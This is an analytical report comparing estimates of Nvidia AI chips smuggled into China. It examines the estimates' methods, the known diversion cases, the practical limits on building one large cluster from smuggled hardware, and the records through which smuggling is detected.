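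Earlier estimates were far lower. Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, expected only hundreds of restricted chips to enter China that year. They thought smugglers who aimed for large volumes could bring in about 5,500 in 2025, with a 95% range of 150 to 200,000. Epoch AI's median for 2025 is 280,000 chips, above the top of that range. An earlier Epoch AI article, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, put the number smuggled in 2024 in the tens of thousands, while its later report puts the figure at 169,000. The trade has probably grown, but much of the increase in the estimates comes from researchers learning more about it.

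### ChinaTalk's figure for 2025

ChinaTalk's total adds the CNAS estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024 to the median of its own simulation for 2025, which is 312,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). It counts each 2024 chip as an H100, but some were probably weaker A100s. Epoch AI allows for these and converts the CNAS estimate to 103,000 H100e, so ChinaTalk's total may be about 37,000 H100e too high.

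ChinaTalk's range is wider than its inputs justify. The bottom is the sum of the low estimates for 2024 and 2025 (17,500 and 176,000), and the top is the sum of the high estimates. Both years are unlikely to have been at the same extreme unless the same error affected both estimates.

ChinaTalk's simulation gave 240,000 H100e for 2025 before the Super Micro indictment. After the indictment, ChinaTalk raised its lower bound on smuggling, which increased the median by 30%.

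Epoch AI dates the ChinaTalk estimate to April 2025, but it must mean April 2026, because the estimate uses the March 2026 indictment. The indictment is therefore not independent evidence for the estimate.

### Epoch AI's two methods

A smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a user in China. Epoch AI therefore estimated the total twice, once from diversions outside China and once from sales inside it, and expected similar results.

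For the first method it listed the alleged diversions of 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed.

| Entries in Epoch AI's list | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Two entries worth $390 million together | 15,600 | 15,600 |
| Eight smaller cases | About 13,000 | About 13,000 |
| Total given by Epoch AI | 157,000 | 282,000 |

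(The rows don't add up exactly, probably because of rounding.)

The list mixes admitted facts, accusations and stories that brokers told reporters. For Hao Global, Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips that the plea agreement indicates reached China, fewer than the 2,200 implied by prosecutors' $50 million figure. The two entries worth $390 million appear to be the Singapore fraud case, in which the chips' final destination is unproven.

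Epoch AI then reduced the total to account for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China, and increased it to account for undiscovered smuggling. The resulting median estimate was about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The second method, like CNAS's, multiplies the number of vendors by sales per vendor. For 2025, Epoch AI widened the range to between 20 and 200 vendors. It also allowed for much larger sellers during the months when the US restricted the H20, because the Financial Times had reported that one, Gate of the Era, sold about $400 million of chips in that period. It assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through vendors and brokers, and raised the total to cover the rest. This gave a median of 700,000 H100e and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The published estimate of 660,000 combines the two methods, with more weight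 on the diversion cases.

### The diversion method by hand

To estimate how many chips were diverted, Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers went to China (midpoint three-quarters), and that anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips went there (midpoint half).

- Super Micro: 75% of 141,000 is about 106,000 H100e.
- Megaspeed: 50% of 111,000 is about 55,000.
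- Everything else on the list comes to about 30,000.
- These add up to about 191,000. Epoch AI assumes that reports are about 80% accurate, which leaves 153,000.

The last step is to divide by the detection rate, the share of all smuggled chips that investigators or journalists discover. Epoch AI's middle value is about 25%. Dividing 153,000 by 0.25 gives 612,000 H100e, fairly close to the 530,000 from the full simulation.

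The next table repeats that division with other detection rates and leaves everything else unchanged.

| Detection rate | Total smuggled (H100e) | Undiscovered chips for each one found |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 191,000 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 255,000 | 0.7 |
| 25% | 612,000 | 3 |
| 10% | 1,530,000 | 9 |

Detection rates of 80% and 10% give results close to the two ends of the simulated range, 180,000 and 1.6 million, so uncertainty about the detection rate alone can produce almost the whole range. Epoch AI also names it as the biggest source of uncertainty and says the evidence doesn't show whether the rate is closer to 10% or 80%.

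Epoch AI gives two upper limits for this rate. The main text has a range of 10% to 80%, and a footnote has 10% to 60% with a median of 24.5%. The simulation probably used 60%, because the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of 10% and 60% is 24.5%, while that of 10% and 80% is about 28%. Using 60% instead of 80% raises the low end of the hand calculation from 191,000 to 255,000.

### Where the detection rate comes from

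No one has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its middle estimate on detection rates for tax evasion, which it puts at about 25%, and corporate fraud, at about 33%. It argues that drug smuggling is a worse comparison because chip smuggling leaves financial records. An investigator who catches a chip smuggler can use years of invoices and bank transfers to find earlier deliveries, while a drug seizure reveals only one shipment.

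That is a sensible reason to expect a higher rate than for drugs, but it doesn't justify 25% in particular. Tax authorities can audit a random sample of returns to find out how much their ordinary checks miss. Nobody has done the same for chip orders, and American investigators can't search data centers in China.

Dividing every case by the same 25% implies that, for the two giant buyers on the list, the equivalent of six more remain undiscovered. That would be strange, because a company that imports billions of dollars of servers seems much easier to spot than one that sends 50 chips to Hong Kong.

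Suppose that investigators and reporters find 80% of the chips that giant buyers divert, but only 10% of those that smaller smugglers divert. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases, after the 80% correction for accuracy, would imply about 161,000 H100e, and the smaller cases about 240,000. The total would be about 400,000 H100e, a third less than with a single detection rate of 25%. Most of the chips would come from small networks, which would make them harder for one buyer to collect.

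Later discoveries give some idea of how much smuggling was hidden. Greg Lui was arrested in the Earthmade case in October 2026, five months after Epoch AI published its list. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* dates the alleged shipments to 2023 and 2024, so at least some of them fell within the list's period but were missing from it. Earthmade's roughly 8,500 chips are less than 2% of the 459,000 H100e that the 25% detection rate treats as undiscovered. One arrest can't establish the true rate, but confirming one this low would require discovering many more cases of that size.

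New cases also make the estimate hard to update. The discovery of Earthmade's 8,500 chips should mostly raise the detection rate and leave the total about the same, because dividing by 25% was already meant to account for undiscovered cases like this one. Adding the chips to the list and still dividing by 25% would instead raise the total by about 27,000.

### The two cases behind most of the total

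Super Micro and Megaspeed account for 89% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list. Nobody has proved that any of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China. The hand calculation of 612,000 H100e falls to about 434,000 if none of them did and rises to about 790,000 if all of them did.

The Super Micro figure has better support. Besides the allegation about $510 million of servers, Epoch AI quotes the indictment's statement that "most of the servers" the defendants had Company-1 order went to China, so it assumes at least half did.

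Epoch AI also seems to overestimate how many chips $2.5 billion would buy. It gets 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, at an average of about $31,000 a chip. H100 servers cost Earthmade about $35,000 a chip, and US prices for B200 servers were nearer $41,000 a chip. At those prices, $2.5 billion would buy about 66,000 chips, or 115,000 H100e instead of 141,000. The final estimate would fall by about 60,000.

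A sceptic could reasonably count half of the Super Micro servers, leave out Megaspeed and the Singapore case, and keep the other assumptions. With Epoch AI's chip counts, this gives about 270,000 H100e at a detection rate of 25% and 85,000 at 80%. Only the larger total would be enough for a large facility.

The total may count some chips from the smaller cases twice. Three brokers who told reporters about their deals account for about 9,000 chips, and they may have bought some of those from networks elsewhere in the list. Even if all 9,000 came from those networks, the overlap would be only about 3% of the total. Megaspeed and Company-1 are probably separate buyers, since Megaspeed reportedly bought from Aivres and Nvidia rather than Super Micro.

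### Why the agreement between the estimates proves little

The medians look fairly close, but the studies share much of their evidence. ChinaTalk took its whole 2024 figure from CNAS. Epoch AI used the CNAS ranges for vendors and sales in its second method and thanked researchers from both earlier studies for their comments. All three rely on the same few newspaper investigations from 2024. If the Journal's 70 sellers typically sold 20 chips a month instead of 130, all three estimates would be too high.

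Epoch AI's two methods aren't fully independent. The same three brokers appear in both sets of evidence, and some of the servers that the Financial Times found on sale in China may have come from the Super Micro scheme. This overlap doesn't cause double counting, because the published figure averages the two methods instead of adding them, but it does affect the range. Averaging independent estimates narrows the range because their errors often partly cancel, but it doesn't reduce errors that both estimates share.

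The combined range starts at 290,000 H100e, higher than the low end of either method alone. Epoch AI also says the true total is almost certainly above 300,000, although its diversion method gives a 5% chance that it is below 180,000. The combined range therefore probably understates the chance of a lower total.

As a rough check, the Financial Times estimated the Chinese market at a minimum of $1 billion over three months, based on deals it could document. Epoch AI converts that into about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. A full year at that rate would be 176,000 H100e, while Epoch AI's median for 2025 is 480,000. Because the newspaper's figure is a minimum, it doesn't refute Epoch AI's. Prosecutors allege that the Super Micro group alone sent hardware worth half that $1 billion to China in three weeks of the same spring. Still, the comparison suggests that reporters couldn't find evidence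 of much of the trade Epoch AI modelled for 2025.

Public records show even less smuggling. C4ADS's 2026 report covers roughly $15 million of chips, and Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* mentions another $6.48 million from an earlier C4ADS investigation. At $25,000 a chip, the total would buy fewer than 900 H100s. ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese demand can't be used to count smuggled chips, because it doesn't distinguish them from any others.

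### The figure of 25,000 and the newer claims

The officials' figure of 25,000 is close to the roughly 27,000 chips left in Epoch AI's list after removing Super Micro and Megaspeed. This may be a coincidence, but someone would get about the same number by adding up the smaller known cases and leaving out large pass-through companies and undiscovered smuggling.

An estimate of 25,000 smuggled chips is low but possible for the end of 2024, since it falls within the CNAS range. It is almost certainly too low for the end of 2025. If even half of Company-1's servers went to China, that half alone contained more than 30,000 chips.

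Nvidia gave Tom's Hardware a figure of under half a percent, based on court cases, which include only smuggling that was detected and prosecuted. The actual trade could be much larger than the company admits. If a quarter of smuggled chips appear in court cases, half a percent there implies about 2% overall, not far from Epoch AI's estimate that 3% of the world's AI computing power had been smuggled to China.

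Other organizations have put the trade at several percent or more. Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) reports that the Institute for Progress assumes smugglers will move 4% of American chipmakers' planned production in 2026, or 276,000 chips. The institute uses this assumption to compare export policies, so the figure isn't evidence of how many chips have been smuggled.

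In November 2026, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis published a much higher estimate, that the smuggled hardware uses more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity. It said the Commerce Department had reached a similar conclusion. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to about 2.1 million H200s or 1.5 million B200s. The H200s would have less total computing power, but even they would amount to 2.1 million H100e, which is above the top of Epoch AI's range.

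SemiAnalysis has not published its chip count or explained how it converted chips to gigawatts. If its gigawatt figure includes power for cooling and the rest of each server, it implies fewer chips. The figure probably also covers most of 2026, while Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025. At US server prices, 1.5 million B200s would cost about $61 billion, more than a quarter of Nvidia's revenue for fiscal 2026. Smuggling on that scale is possible over several years, but an unexplained total is not enough evidence for it.

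According to DonanımHaber's *Jensen Huang'ın ayrılışında Çin'e kaçırılan milyarlarca dolarlık çiplerin etkisi olabilir*, The Information reported an allegation that Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang, helped move about 240,000 Nvidia chips worth $7.5 billion to China. The allegation is hard to reconcile with Megaspeed's customs records. It concerns mostly H100s and H200s, while the records show far fewer chips, more than half of them Blackwells. If the allegation is true, most of the chips came through other companies or never appeared in those records.

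News reports have also misquoted the existing estimates. Fernholz, in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*, says Epoch AI estimated that about two million chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's April report gave a median estimate of 466,000 chips, and the top of its range was about 1.1 million.

### A national total and a single facility

Epoch AI's median estimate would fill six large data centers, measured by computing power, and the low end of its range would fill almost three. But the estimate combines A100s, Hoppers and Blackwells, and covers all buyers over two years, from university laboratories to large technology companies. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, similarly argues that the importance of China's whole chip supply depends on whether China can concentrate enough of it for one laboratory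 to match American ones.

To collect 100,000 H100e by the end of 2025, one buyer would have needed about 15% of all smuggled computing power based on Epoch AI's median estimate, 22% based on ChinaTalk's, and 34% based on the low end of Epoch AI's range. Getting 15% seems possible for a company as large as Alibaba or ByteDance, but getting 34% would be difficult without driving up prices.

Epoch AI's second method gives a hint of how many smuggled chips go directly to large users. If 82% of the chips passed through vendors and brokers, users in China arranged the other 18% themselves, or about 119,000 H100e at the median. One company could have received most of that, or dozens could have shared it. Brokers can serve large customers too, but the biggest order any of them described to reporters was for 4,800 chips. A buyer would have needed about 20 such orders to reach 100,000 chips.

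## Whether smuggled chips could fill and run one large facility

A buyer who relied on small smugglers would need dozens of them to fill a large facility. According to Epoch AI's reading of the plea agreement, Hao Global, the Houston front company, got 1,776 chips to China. Delivering the 115,000 chips in the Xinjiang and Qinghai plans would take about 65 networks of that size, and delivering 100,000 would take about 56.

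Epoch AI's figures for Company-1, the pass-through company that bought the servers in the Super Micro case, imply a price of about $31,000 a chip. At that price, the $510 million of servers that allegedly went to China in about three weeks would have held about 16,000 chips, somewhat more than the 12,500 to 14,500 that server prices in other cases suggest. At that rate, one large pass-through company could fill a large facility with six such deliveries over about four months.

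Company-1 can't have kept up that pace for long, because it bought $2.5 billion of servers over two years, an average of about $72 million every three weeks. Those purchases come to roughly 80,000 chips. The Xinjiang and Qinghai plans called for 1.4 times as many, with 80,500 for Yiwu alone. A buyer like Company-1 could therefore have supplied Yiwu in two years, but only by sending it every server.

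### What a large cluster needs besides chips

When a company trains a model on thousands of chips, the chips keep exchanging results, so the slowest ones hold up the rest. The company therefore wants identical servers, at least within each group of chips that works closely together.

Smugglers don't always deliver complete servers with matching chips. Hsu's $55.6 million order from Lenovo was for 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s, according to The Wire China. The two chips calculate at the same speed, but the H200 has more memory, so a job that fills an H200 won't fit on an H100. Hsu was also buying 300 baseboards rather than whole servers, so his customer would still have had to find processors, network cards, power supplies and cases for them.

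The network alone is a large purchase. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a government could hide 100,000 H100e on the seabed, and much of what it lists also applies on land. Servers plug into "leaf" switches, and "spine" switches connect the leaves to one another. One reference design for 8,192 chips has 256 leaf switches and 36 spine switches.

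At the same ratio, 100,000 chips would need about 3,100 leaf switches and 440 spine switches. Teague and colleagues expect only hundreds of leaf switches, which would have to be larger. Either way, the operator has to find a lot of equipment that US controls also cover, unless it can use Chinese switches.

The racks have to stand close together because copper cables between them work up to about three meters, and the optical cables that connect servers to leaf switches reach roughly 50 meters. Engineers have to plan the layout in advance, which is difficult if they don't know which servers will arrive next month. The whole cluster also needs around 150 megawatts of electricity, and cooling to match.

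Software is probably the smallest obstacle. Anyone can download Nvidia's basic drivers and programming tools, and Chinese laboratories have used them for years. The hard part is noticing quickly that one of 100,000 chips has gone wrong and restarting the job without it.

### Eight-chip servers and 72-chip racks

The 72-chip Blackwell rack in the Shanghai loan documents is a GB300 NVL72. The Straits Times reports that this model is two meters tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. A facility with 100,000 chips would need about 1,400 of these racks.

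GSMinfo's *У Китаї знайшли заборонені сервери NVIDIA Blackwell, попри експортні обмеження США* notes that these racks are also liquid-cooled. Coolant pumped through pipes carries heat away from the chips, so a hall built for fan-cooled servers needs new plumbing before it can house these racks. A working rack has to be drained and disconnected before it is moved, then tested for leaks when it arrives. A technician can swap a faulty eight-chip server for a spare, but a fault in a rack's cooling or shared links can stop 72 chips at once.

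The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* relays an account that six people gave The Information, a technology news site. They said that dealers had Blackwells delivered legally to Southeast Asian data centers, where Nvidia or a partner company set up the servers and checked that they worked. The dealers then took the servers apart, got them through customs under false pretenses and rebuilt them in China. They used eight-chip servers, which are easier to transport and maintain.

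If that account is right, the buyers got Nvidia's help with installation before the diversion and started with machines that had already worked. They still had to connect the servers to a new network without Nvidia's help. Nvidia said it had no evidence of such sites.

### Failures, spares and repair

Chips in a large cluster fail often, even with the manufacturer's support. While Meta was training the largest version of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the training run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. At the same fault rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 1,400 interruptions a month, or one every half hour. If each one stopped a job running on the whole cluster for ten minutes, the cluster would be idle a third of the time. Any operator of a cluster that size has to design its software to handle these faults.

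Some interruptions come from software bugs or loose cables rather than dead chips. Teague and colleagues say some common repairs only require unplugging a network connector and plugging it back in. If half of the interruptions required replacing a chip, the operator would need about 700 replacement chips a month.

The calculation can also use an estimate from people in the Chinese repair trade, who told Reuters that an Nvidia chip generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, depending on use and maintenance (Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg, *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, 2025). The table shows both calculations for 100,000 chips.

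| Assumption | Chips to repair or replace each month |
|---|---|
| Meta's rate, with half the interruptions due to a failed chip | 700 |
| Meta's rate, with every interruption due to a failed chip | 1,400 |
| Each chip needs repair after five years | 1,700 |
| Each chip needs repair after two years | 4,200 |

The repairers' figures are higher partly because they see old, heavily used chips, while Meta's chips were fairly new. A facility running smuggled chips would probably start near the top of the table and move down it as its chips aged.

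About a dozen small companies in China were repairing banned Nvidia chips by July 2025. One said it could repair up to 500 a month, and another up to 200. If the other ten each matched the smaller one, together they could all repair 2,700 chips a month. That would be enough for a large facility in its early years, if its H100s were repaired before anyone else's, but not for an aging one. The estimate is generous because it accepts both companies' claims and assumes that the rest are about as big.

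The trade can grow quickly, though. The owners of the larger company had spent 15 years fixing gaming cards and turned to AI chips only in late 2024. Less than a year later they had a test room with space for 256 servers, where they could reproduce a customer's data center.

Repair prices wouldn't deter an operator that had already paid for 100,000 chips. At 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) each, 1,400 repairs a month would cost $2 million to $4 million, while the chips alone would cost about $2.5 billion before any smuggler's markup. The operator could also hire its own technicians.

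Chips that can't be repaired are a bigger problem. Outside China, Nvidia usually replaces defective chips under a three-year warranty, but a facility using smuggled chips has to find its own spares. If a third of 1,400 monthly failures were beyond repair, the facility would need about 470 replacement chips a month, roughly twice what Hao Global delivered, or about 17,000 over three years. The operator could buy them all at the start or take working chips from servers that had failed in other ways.

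The repair companies mostly worked on H100s and A100s, so their experience may not apply to Blackwells, especially those in liquid-cooled racks. Nvidia has claimed that smuggled chips are a "nonstarter" without its support, but given the Chinese repair trade, that claim seems too strong for Hoppers. An operator without Nvidia's support spends more money and loses operating time, but a patient one could probably keep most of a Hopper cluster running.

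### The largest groups of smuggled chips found so far

The largest brokered order that any one buyer is known to have received was for 2,400 H100s, far fewer than 100,000 chips. The broker known as William arranged it for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. According to a press account that Epoch AI quotes, an order of that size triggered a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. The buyer had prepared for such a visit, and the chips still went on to China.

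This case offers evidence for both sides. Nvidia checked a buyer of 2,400 chips, as sceptics would expect, but the check failed to catch the smuggling. A smuggler who wanted 100,000 chips would need 42 orders of that size and would have to pass a visit for each, or find a single buyer big enough to need only a few visits.

Nyocor, the Tianjin energy company, had one of the larger projects in the Xinjiang plan, yet the 250 servers of its first phase would have held fewer chips than William's order. One known broker could have supplied all of them. Infinigence, the intended tenant, did not need one giant machine to sell computing power as a utility. If the other investors in Yiwu had similar plans, the compound might have been dozens of medium-sized clusters on one site, each small enough to be supplied by a network that investigators already know about.

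Chinese loan records list servers at one site, the Yangtze River Delta Project in Shanghai. A subsidiary of Shanghai Longteng, a company that Megaspeed's founder Alice Huang set up but left in 2017, pledged 193 servers there as collateral in January 2025, according to El Financiero's *Empresa de Alice Huang tenía chips Nvidia prohibidos en China* (2026). The company's filings list 22 Dell servers with H800s and 52 Super Micro servers with H100s or H200s (Engadget's *Bloomberg details web of Chinese AI companies with smuggled NVIDIA chips*). A neighboring company, Shanghai Kezhan, reported 32 more servers with H200s.

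If all of these servers hold eight chips each, they contain about 1,800 chips, and the GB300 rack adds another 72. That is about 2% of the chips in a large facility. The true number may be much higher, because the records cover only hardware that someone borrowed against. The records confirm that smuggled servers from several makers can end up at one address, but also that the result is a mix of chips with several owners.

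Dell sold the 22 servers to Aperia, a Singapore cloud company and official Nvidia partner, according to a person familiar with the deal. Singapore arrested Aperia's chief executive in February 2025 on charges of defrauding server suppliers, and he has pleaded not guilty. That appears to be part of the $390 million fraud case, in which prosecutors had not proven where the servers ended up. At least a few of those servers now seem to have reached China.

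The $510 million of Super Micro servers all went to Alibaba, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*, though Alibaba denies it. If that is right, it would be the largest alleged delivery to a single customer. The servers' chips, about 16,000 of them, would be a sixth of the number in a large facility, and more than enough for a serious training cluster if Alibaba put them in one place.

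### Smuggled or rented Blackwells

Chinese laboratories have reportedly used Blackwells in much larger groups than the Shanghai records show. The sources who described the dismantled servers to The Information said DeepSeek was training its next model on thousands of smuggled Blackwells. In February 2026, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that the chips were probably clustered at DeepSeek's data center in Inner Mongolia (The Straits Times' *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*). The official wouldn't say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek got the chips. If both accounts are right, smugglers have already supplied one site with a working cluster of several thousand Blackwells.

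In November, Will DePue's group, Unemployment Labs, found technical evidence of which chips were used to train models whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the billions of numbers that determine a model's answers. Before training, software sets them to random values that depend partly on how many processor cores the chip has. *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* (Mahadik, 2026) describes how the researchers recovered traces of these starting values and searched for the hardware that would reproduce them. The method correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their chips.

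The starting values of six Chinese models released since April 2026 matched Blackwells. The researchers also ran the test on real Blackwell chips for two of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and the match held. This is strong evidence that Blackwells created the starting values. Blackwells were very likely also used for training, though the researchers say the match doesn't prove this. They also say that the results "do not establish where the chips were located", according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026).

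In the results, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3 match the B200 or B300, which come in eight-chip servers of the kind smugglers prefer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and two others match the GB200 or GB300, which Nvidia puts in its 72-chip racks. Because those racks are so hard to move, a laboratory that used thousands of these chips is more likely to have rented them abroad than smuggled them.

This fits White House science adviser Michael Kratsios's allegation that Moonshot had acquired GB300 servers and used GB300 systems in Thailand, reported in Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*. DeepSeek may have trained one version of V4 on smuggled servers and the other on rented racks. But a smuggler got at least one rack to Shanghai, so the type of chip isn't enough to tell whether the hardware was smuggled or rented.

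Models from Alibaba, Tencent and several other developers matched Hopper chips. The test can't distinguish a banned H100 from a legally bought H800, so it provides no evidence for or against the allegation about Alibaba and the Super Micro servers.

### The chips at China's largest known sites

A facility with 100,000 smuggled chips would probably be among the biggest data centers in China. According to Epoch AI's directory, three large ones use chips that their owners could get legally. The table uses the directory's pages on Huawei's Horinger site, *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) and *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026).

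| Site | Computing power (H100e) | Power for computing equipment | Chips, by Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | 123,000 | 221 MW | Huawei Ascend 910C |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 81,000 | 170 MW | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C |
| Alibaba Zhangbei, Hebei | 32,000 | 169 MW | Nvidia H20 |

Epoch AI has not seen inside the buildings, so it estimates their power from satellite pictures of the cooling equipment, and their computing power from how efficient the likely chips are and how many were available. The pictures are also consistent with other chips. If 100,000 H100s need 150 megawatts, Zhangbei has enough power for about 113,000 of them and Ulanqab for about 147,000. Nothing suggests that either site holds that many smuggled Hoppers, but the satellite evidence can't rule it out, especially at Ulanqab, where even the user's identity (possibly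 ByteDance) is a guess.

If the estimates are right, Ulanqab runs about 160,000 Huawei chips and Zhangbei more than 200,000 H20s, so Chinese companies can house, power and cool chips by the hundred thousand. But they had the chipmakers' help, since Huawei supports its own chips and Nvidia could legally support the H20 when it sold them. No known operator has built a site of this size with chips whose maker refused to help.

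### Several smaller sites instead of one

A company with smuggled chips in ten places might not need to bring them together, depending on what it wants to do with them.

Running a finished model is easy to split up, because a small group of chips can answer a user's request on its own. Kimi K3 is unusually large, with 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its weights), and Moonshot reportedly recommends running it on at least 64 connected chips, or eight servers. A company with 100,000 chips could run about 1,500 copies of the model, in one building or spread across a hundred. Different groups can use different chips, as long as the servers within each group match. For this work, the mixed lots that smugglers deliver are nearly as good as the chips in a purpose-built facility.

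Running models is also the work for which Chinese companies least need smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) guesses from the postings that Chinese laboratories often run models on domestic chips but rarely use those chips for the main training of large models. A laboratory with a limited supply of smuggled Nvidia chips can save them for training.

Training is harder to split because the chips have to exchange so much data, and connections between cities are slower than those inside a building. Moonshot seems to have done it. The Information reported that the company trained K3 on Blackwells from at least two Chinese cloud providers because no single provider could supply enough, and that its engineers tuned the network between the separate data centers.

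That shortage supports the sceptics. DePue's group estimates that K3 needed thousands of Blackwells for two to three months. If a prominent Chinese company couldn't rent that many from one Chinese provider, it is hard to believe that any provider had 100,000 to spare. But the providers may have kept their best chips for themselves, and it is unclear from the report whether their data centers were in China.

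Training a leading Chinese model apparently doesn't require a large facility. DePue's group estimates that some of the training clusters cost $200 million to $300 million, at about $70,000 a chip including the rest of the data center. That is roughly 2,900 to 4,300 Blackwells, or 7,000 to 11,000 H100e. The group says it is not confident in its chip counts, which cover the final training run but not the experiments before it.

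DeepSeek reported training its older V3 model on even fewer chips, 2,048 H800s, according to Sherwood News' *The trillion dollar mystery surrounding DeepSeek's Nvidia GPUs*. Meta used 49,152 H100s in two clusters for its Llama 3.1 models. If the Super Micro servers allegedly sent to China in three weeks all contained B200s, they held about 12,500 chips, enough for about three clusters of the size DePue's group describes.

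A company that wants to match the largest American training runs can't rely on smuggled chips. American clusters have grown a great deal since xAI trained Grok 3 on about 100,000 H100s. Moonshot wants its next model, K4, to be significantly larger than K3 and is looking for more Blackwells to train it. It has asked at least one European data center about renting clusters of 8,000 or more chips, mainly to run its models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

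## How long a large flow can go unnoticed

Filling a large facility would take many months even for a buyer like Company-1, and years for anyone smaller. The supply line has to stay open throughout, but it doesn't necessarily have to stay secret. In several known cases, shipments continued well after officials or compliance staff became suspicious.

### Who can see the traces

Rajaraman and colleagues point out that investigators used shipping and payment records to work out the routes in the ALX and Earthmade cases months or years after the fact. Companies, banks and governments each hold some of these records, but few can see a whole route.

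The server maker is best placed to notice that a customer is suddenly buying a lot. Company-1, for example, grew into one of Super Micro's 15 largest buyers, according to Fortune (2026). But sales records only show who ordered the servers, so they can't reveal where the servers went next.

Government investigators generally have to ask for sales records. The Commerce Department opened its inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024 but did not request Nvidia's records of direct and indirect sales to the company until May 2025, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026).

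A maker can match a serial number to a sale, as Gigabyte did with the rack in Shanghai, but only after someone sees the number in China. Smugglers also replace the labels. Fox wrote that agents in the New Jersey warehouse found boxes with new serial numbers, product numbers and QR codes. Electronic methods can tell individual chips apart without a label, but they don't reveal where a chip is.

US exporters must file an electronic declaration for any shipment worth $2,500 or more, and federal agents can search the database. In May 2025, agents looked up the shipping company that served the relabeling network. Since March 12, the company had been declaring shipments of "adapter groups" and similar goods to an air freight facility near Toronto's airport. It stated that no license was required and gave no export classification code. The government had held the suspicious filings for about two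 months before a tip led agents to them. Foreign customs data helped reporters add up Megaspeed's imports, but false descriptions can hide shipments from that kind of search too.

Payments are harder to disguise. ALX's money came from Hong Kong and mainland China, not from its supposed customers. Earthmade's $176 million came from shipping companies, which normally charge to carry goods rather than pay for them. But banks don't see the cargo, and a payment from a cloud company to a server maker looks ordinary. The money for Company-1's servers passed through New York financial institutions, according to Nonproarchive.

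Nvidia and the server makers also receive warranty claims, which the owner of a smuggled chip has little reason to file. If half of the interruptions in Meta's training run came from failed chips, a company running 60,000 H100s at the same failure rate would need about 400 replacements a month. A supplier that received no claims from such a customer would have reason to ask why. There might be an innocent explanation, such as the servers still being in storage, and no published account of these cases mentions anyone using missing claims as a clue.

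End-use checks are the most direct test of whether the machines are where they should be. BIS needs the host country's cooperation to carry them out, and inspectors can be fooled. EconoTimes reports that Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in its August 2025 audit, but prosecutors say the servers were dummies. During the Commerce Department's inspection that December, Sun allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

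A server count also means little unless someone compares it with the customer's total purchases. At the server prices used earlier, Company-1's $2.5 billion would have bought about 7,600 to 8,900 servers. Even if the 2,107 servers counted had all been real, they would have been about a quarter of that total, though the audit may have covered just one warehouse or some of the orders.

Inspectors who find genuine machines may still not know where they will end up. US officials who visited a data center of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary in September 2024 found some chips still in their boxes. They suspected the chips might go on to China but had no firm proof, according to UDN's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國*, which relays a New York Times investigation.

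Other traces appear only once the chips are in China. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* describes Chinese tax invoices for about 300 restricted servers, which the company Sharetronic sold to a Shenzhen subsidiary for $92 million. At eight chips each, the servers would hold about 2,400 chips, slightly more than Hao Global delivered. Sharetronic had little reason to keep the deal off its tax records, because buying the servers didn't break Chinese law.

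### From first shipment to public charge

The table gives the main dates in four cases and the number of chips that moved before the supply stopped. The Megaspeed row begins with the company's founding because nobody has shown that it diverted any chips.

| Case | Start | First known suspicion | Supply cut off | Public charge or listing | Chips moved first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | October 2022 | Not disclosed | By July 2025, when agents searched its office | August 2025 | 800–3,600 |
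| Hao Global | October 2024 | By February 2025 | May 2025, when agents arrested Hsu | December 2025 | About 2,200 |
| Super Micro | About October 2023 | Compliance holds, date not disclosed | Not disclosed | March 2026 | At least 12,500–14,500 alleged |
| Megaspeed | 2023 | 2024 | June 2025, when Nvidia stopped selling to it | November 2026 | 136,000 imported; diversion unproven |

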